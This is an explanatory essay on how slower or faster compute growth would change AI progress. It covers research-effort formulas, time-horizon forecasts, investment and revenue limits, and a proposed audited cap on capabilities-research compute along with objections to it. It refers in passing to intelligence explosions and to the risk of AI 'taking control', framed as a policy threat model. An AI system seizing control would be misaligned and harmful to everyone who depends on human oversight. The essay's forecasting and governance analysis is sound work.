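If labs' compute grew more slowly, AI progress would slow for two reasons. Final training runs would grow more slowly, and so would the experiment compute that labs use to find more efficient algorithms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the two losses would multiply. Faster compute growth would increase both factors, and those gains would also multiply.

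### How a slowdown counts twice

In Greenblatt's formula for research effort, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute has an exponent of 0.45. If experiment compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as AI chip sales did on average from 2022 to 2025, it multiplies research effort by $3.3^{0.45} \approx 1.71$ a year. At the more recent rate of 2.5-fold the factor is 1.51, and at 1.5-fold it is 1.20. If research effort stopped growing, algorithms would improve more and more slowly, because improvements get harder to find.

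The table shows how both losses affect effective compute. It assumes that research labour doubles every year and that training compute grows as fast as experiment compute. It also assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as research effort, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. The last column compares growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

| Compute growth per year | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Pace of progress |
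|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 8.3 times | 100% |
| 2.5 times | 2.2 times | 5.5 times | 81% |
| 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 46% |

If the lab in the bottom row could slow the growth of its training runs without affecting its experiments, the pace would fall to 63% instead of 46%. The loss from fewer experiments also builds up gradually, because a lab that buys fewer new chips keeps the ones it has.

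Extra labour could make up for the missing experiments, but not for the missing training compute. To keep research effort growing as fast as it would with 3.3-fold annual compute growth, the yearly growth multiple for labour would have to be about 1.25 times its normal value if compute grew 2.5-fold, and 1.9 times if compute grew 1.5-fold. A workforce that normally doubles every year would have to grow 2.5-fold a year in the first case and 3.8-fold in the second.

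The answer changes if labour and compute are strong complements. The next table shows how much labour a lab would need, as a multiple of today's, to stay on the 3.3-fold path. It compares Greenblatt's formula, where σ is 1, with a version that has the same weights but a σ of 0.5.

| Compute growth per year | σ | Labour needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
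| 2.5 times | 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 times | 1 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 4.9 | No amount is enough |

If compute and labour are strong complements, a mild slowdown in compute growth matters slightly less than Greenblatt's formula implies. Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year still outpaces labour that doubles, so labour remains the scarcer input. But once compute grows more slowly than labour, extra labour soon can't make up for the missing compute, because there is a limit to how much it can add. AI agents could make research labour grow much more than twofold a year, and then even 2.5-fold growth in compute might be too slow.

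### From compute to longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply this reasoning to METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model it grows at the rate

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\,(g_{\text{training}} + r\,g_{\text{experiments}})$$

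The two rates in brackets are the growth rates of training and experiment compute, $r$ is the returns to research, and $\gamma$ measures how much the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises. They estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast and doubles every 14 months.

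They tested one part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share nearly the same methods, so comparing them separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude, but it levelled off a little among the largest models. Two families are also not much evidence.

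Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. They forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years instead of four. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The delays would also be longer if the levelling off is real. For example, a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

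The main version of the model leaves out research labour, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. An appendix adds human researchers, whose number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Neither version allows for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026, and METR says this did not come from faster growth in training compute, which is evidence that progress and compute need not stay in proportion.

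### Longer waits for bigger projects

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that labs' compute would soon grow more slowly because bigger projects take longer to build. Investors do not know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so rather than fund it all at once, they are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see how much money the resulting AI makes and then decide on the next one. A lab can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion expansion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

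On these figures, each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits delay this to about 2035.

The delay can reach five years if each expansion has to finish before the next begins, even though growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. A 2.2-fold expansion is about a third of a tenfold one on a log scale, so each expansion adds four months to the wait. Five successive expansions then take 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 months instead of 12 each, or ten years in total instead of five. During the last, compute grows only about 1.3-fold a year.

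The result depends heavily on the length of the extra wait. The essay also says a tenfold increase could plausibly add only four months, which by the same arithmetic would bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to about 2032. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

So far, labs have not waited for each expansion to pay off. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. Epoch AI reports that in April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of capacity. The forecast fits the largest single sites better, since their growth is about to pause. In the early 2020s, CSET also warned that the cost of training and the limited supply of chips would soon slow the growth of compute, and that the slowdown "may have already begun". Training compute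 has kept growing about fivefold a year since.

### How much of the economy can go to chips

Spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to reach almost 1% of the world's economic output in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If it kept growing by 70% a year and the world economy hardly grew, it would pass 10% in a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the possibility that "we 'run out of GDP'", and credit the argument to forthcoming work by Basil Halperin, a co-author. Productivity would have to grow fast enough to pay for the investment.

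Compute would still grow under this limit. If yearly spending stayed flat and chips kept getting 30% more cost-effective a year, the world's total compute would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, before settling near 1.3-fold. Within about three years, flat spending would therefore lead to the scenario in the bottom row of the first table, where AI progresses at a little less than half its former pace.

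Local opposition could slow construction well before the economy does. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Revenue that buys more chips

Better AI earns more money, which labs can use to buy more chips and build still better AI. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

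The strength of this loop depends on how much extra revenue a lab gets from extra compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the AI 2027 scenario, finds that the leading AI company's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, on the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Together these figures imply that doubling training compute multiplies revenue by

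$$10^{4.5/15} \approx 2$$

A lab that spent a fixed share of its revenue on chips could then pay for each doubling of its compute with the revenue from the previous one. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, while the index rises by 15 points a year. In that case, doubling compute would raise revenue by only 60% to 80%, and the lab would need better algorithms or outside investors to keep doubling its compute.

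Better algorithms would help, because they also make models more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of the different loops, and progress accelerates on its own if the total exceeds 1. Their rough estimate for AI-assisted research, a 9% productivity gain per point against a threshold of 15%, corresponds to a strength of 0.6. If revenue rises by 60% when compute doubles, the revenue loop adds about 0.7, which takes the total past 1. They have not yet estimated this version of their condition, and this calculation makes the condition look easier to meet than it is. Some of the past growth in revenue came from new products and wider use rather than higher scores, and the calculation assumes that a lab can always buy more chips at the same price.

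One lab can come close to that by outbidding others, but the whole industry cannot while memory and factories limit the supply. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows for this by making costs rise more than quadratically with the rate of investment, so doubling the speed of the build-out more than quadruples these costs. Without large enough frictions, such models produce implausibly high investment figures. Epoch AI reports that GATE's calculations favour investing $25 trillion in AI at once, a result it calls dubious.

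The revenue loop can also slow AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut their investment if AI earns less than they hoped. Training compute would then grow more slowly, the next models would improve less, and revenue could disappoint again. Labs would have to rely more on better algorithms but would have less money for the experiments that produce them.

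### Compute in timeline models

Forecasts of when AI will automate its own development depend on assumptions about compute. Older models, such as GATE and Tom Davidson's earlier model, split research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate them. In these models, the share of tasks AI can do and the compute for experiments and for running AI workers determine how fast algorithms improve.

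The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many useful experiments a lab can run, and taste determines how much the lab learns from each one. Coding labour and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87 at the median setting, and even unlimited coding labour raises research effort only about 15-fold. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less because the lab runs short of experiment compute.

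Research taste has no such ceiling near the human range. A lab with a fixed number of chips can keep accelerating if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The model's forecasts of a fast intelligence explosion therefore depend mostly on AI getting better at choosing experiments. The model may still underestimate what labour can do, because it does not allow a lab with millions of AI workers to shift towards research that needs less compute. It also leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which could speed up the supply of compute within a year or so.

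In an online discussion, one of the model's developers calculated what would happen if training and experiment compute stopped growing. With settings under which AI fully automates coding in 2030 without a freeze, a freeze at the start of 2027 delayed that date to 2039. A freeze at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031, because the freeze had little time to slow progress. Both freezes lengthened the next stage, between automated coding and superintelligence, from about 16 months to at least four years.

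The group changed the model in August 2026 to simulate the training run of the leading AI system. In the new version, a better algorithm helps only the training that a lab does after discovering it, which makes very fast intelligence explosions less likely. The change also lets the group test policies that take compute away from AI development, which affect both training and experiments.

Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic came out, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably be able to replace all of a lab's human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed its development. If the forecast is right, slower growth in the chip supply would come too late to have much effect. A government or company that wanted more time would have to withdraw compute that labs were already using for research.

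### Capping the compute for research

Dean and Larsen propose slowing AI progress by moving chips from research to customers. Labs would limit the share of their compute that goes to "capabilities R&D", which includes experiments, producing training data, training more capable models and running AI agents that help with any of these. In one of their examples, this share falls from 64% to 19%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. The share for research that does little to make AI more capable, such as safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities R&D at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

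Simple calculations suggest that a year is plausible. Cutting research's share of a lab's compute from 64% to 15% reduces research compute about 4.3-fold. If the lab's total compute grows fourfold a year, research compute returns to its original level after almost 13 months. If total compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, this takes 19 months, so the effect of a cap on research's share lasts longer when chips are scarce.

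The other calculation uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. This fivefold gain lies between the 2.8-fold gain in research effort under Greenblatt's formula and the tenfold gain in training speed. By the same relationship, a 4.3-fold cut in compute would slow progress about 2.8-fold. Progress that would normally take seven months would take 19, again a delay of a year.

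The delay could be much shorter if labs can replace compute with labour. The table shows how the 4.3-fold cut would affect algorithmic progress, using Greenblatt's weights, and how much extra labour would undo the effect.

| σ | Slowdown with the same labour | Labour needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | No amount is enough |
| 0.83 | 2.0 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 1.9 times | 3.3 times |
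| 2.58 | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |

The immediate slowdown is fairly similar in every row, but the lab's ability to recover from it varies with σ. Anthropic's researchers may have become several times as productive in a single year. Another gain of that size would undo the cut's effect on algorithms if σ is 1, and possibly if it is 0.83, but not if it is 0.5.

The cap is harder to escape this way because it also covers the chips that run AI researchers. A lab could run more AI researchers only by giving up experiments or training. If agents did all the research and the lab cut every use of compute in proportion, research effort would fall 4.3-fold whatever the value of σ. The lab would have to make up the loss with human staff, or with agents that were smarter or needed less compute.

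### Objections to the cap

A cap works only if outsiders can check it. Under the proposal, labs would log every job on their chips, AI systems and people would classify the jobs, and an independent auditor would verify the totals. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. They worry most that labs would misclassify such research or run it on chips outside the audited fleet. They argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a lab that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more research compute than the cap allows.

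Moving chips to customers also strengthens the revenue loop. In the example, a lab has 2.7 times as much compute to sell, and it could spend the extra income on a larger fleet. Because the cap limits research to a share of the lab's compute, a larger fleet allows more research. A limit on the total amount of compute used for research would avoid this but would treat growing and shrinking labs very differently.

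Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a more serious problem with Plan A, an earlier AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 while the world kept building chips. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, the intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast in 2033, or about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

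A one-year cap would allow a much smaller build-up, but once it was lifted, the chips serving customers could return to research within days. That would raise research compute 4.3-fold, on top of the growth in the fleet. The objection is strongest if compute is hard to replace. In that case, a shortage of chips might have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether, and stockpiling chips while holding back research could make one possible later.

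Forethought leans towards the opposite policy of first limiting new chips and letting software improve slowly. If that proved dangerous, governments could bring more chips online later, whereas few companies or countries would agree to destroy chips they already had. But it also accepts that progress through more compute is probably safer than progress through new algorithms. With plenty of compute, labs can build capable models that reason in readable text, and may have less need for designs that nobody can follow.

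Some proposals would restrict things besides research compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests capping models' scores on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or barring labs from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. The second rule would restrain the loop in which each model helps build the next, even if labour could easily replace compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours several layers of limits on research compute, plus a tax on deploying very capable models, over an outright pause.

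Dean and Larsen think their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and they say they are not very confident in any single detail. They want governments to use the extra year to agree on something more durable. Their case for audited disclosure depends less on the length of the delay, because almost any limit on AI research would need a way to find out what labs do with their chips.
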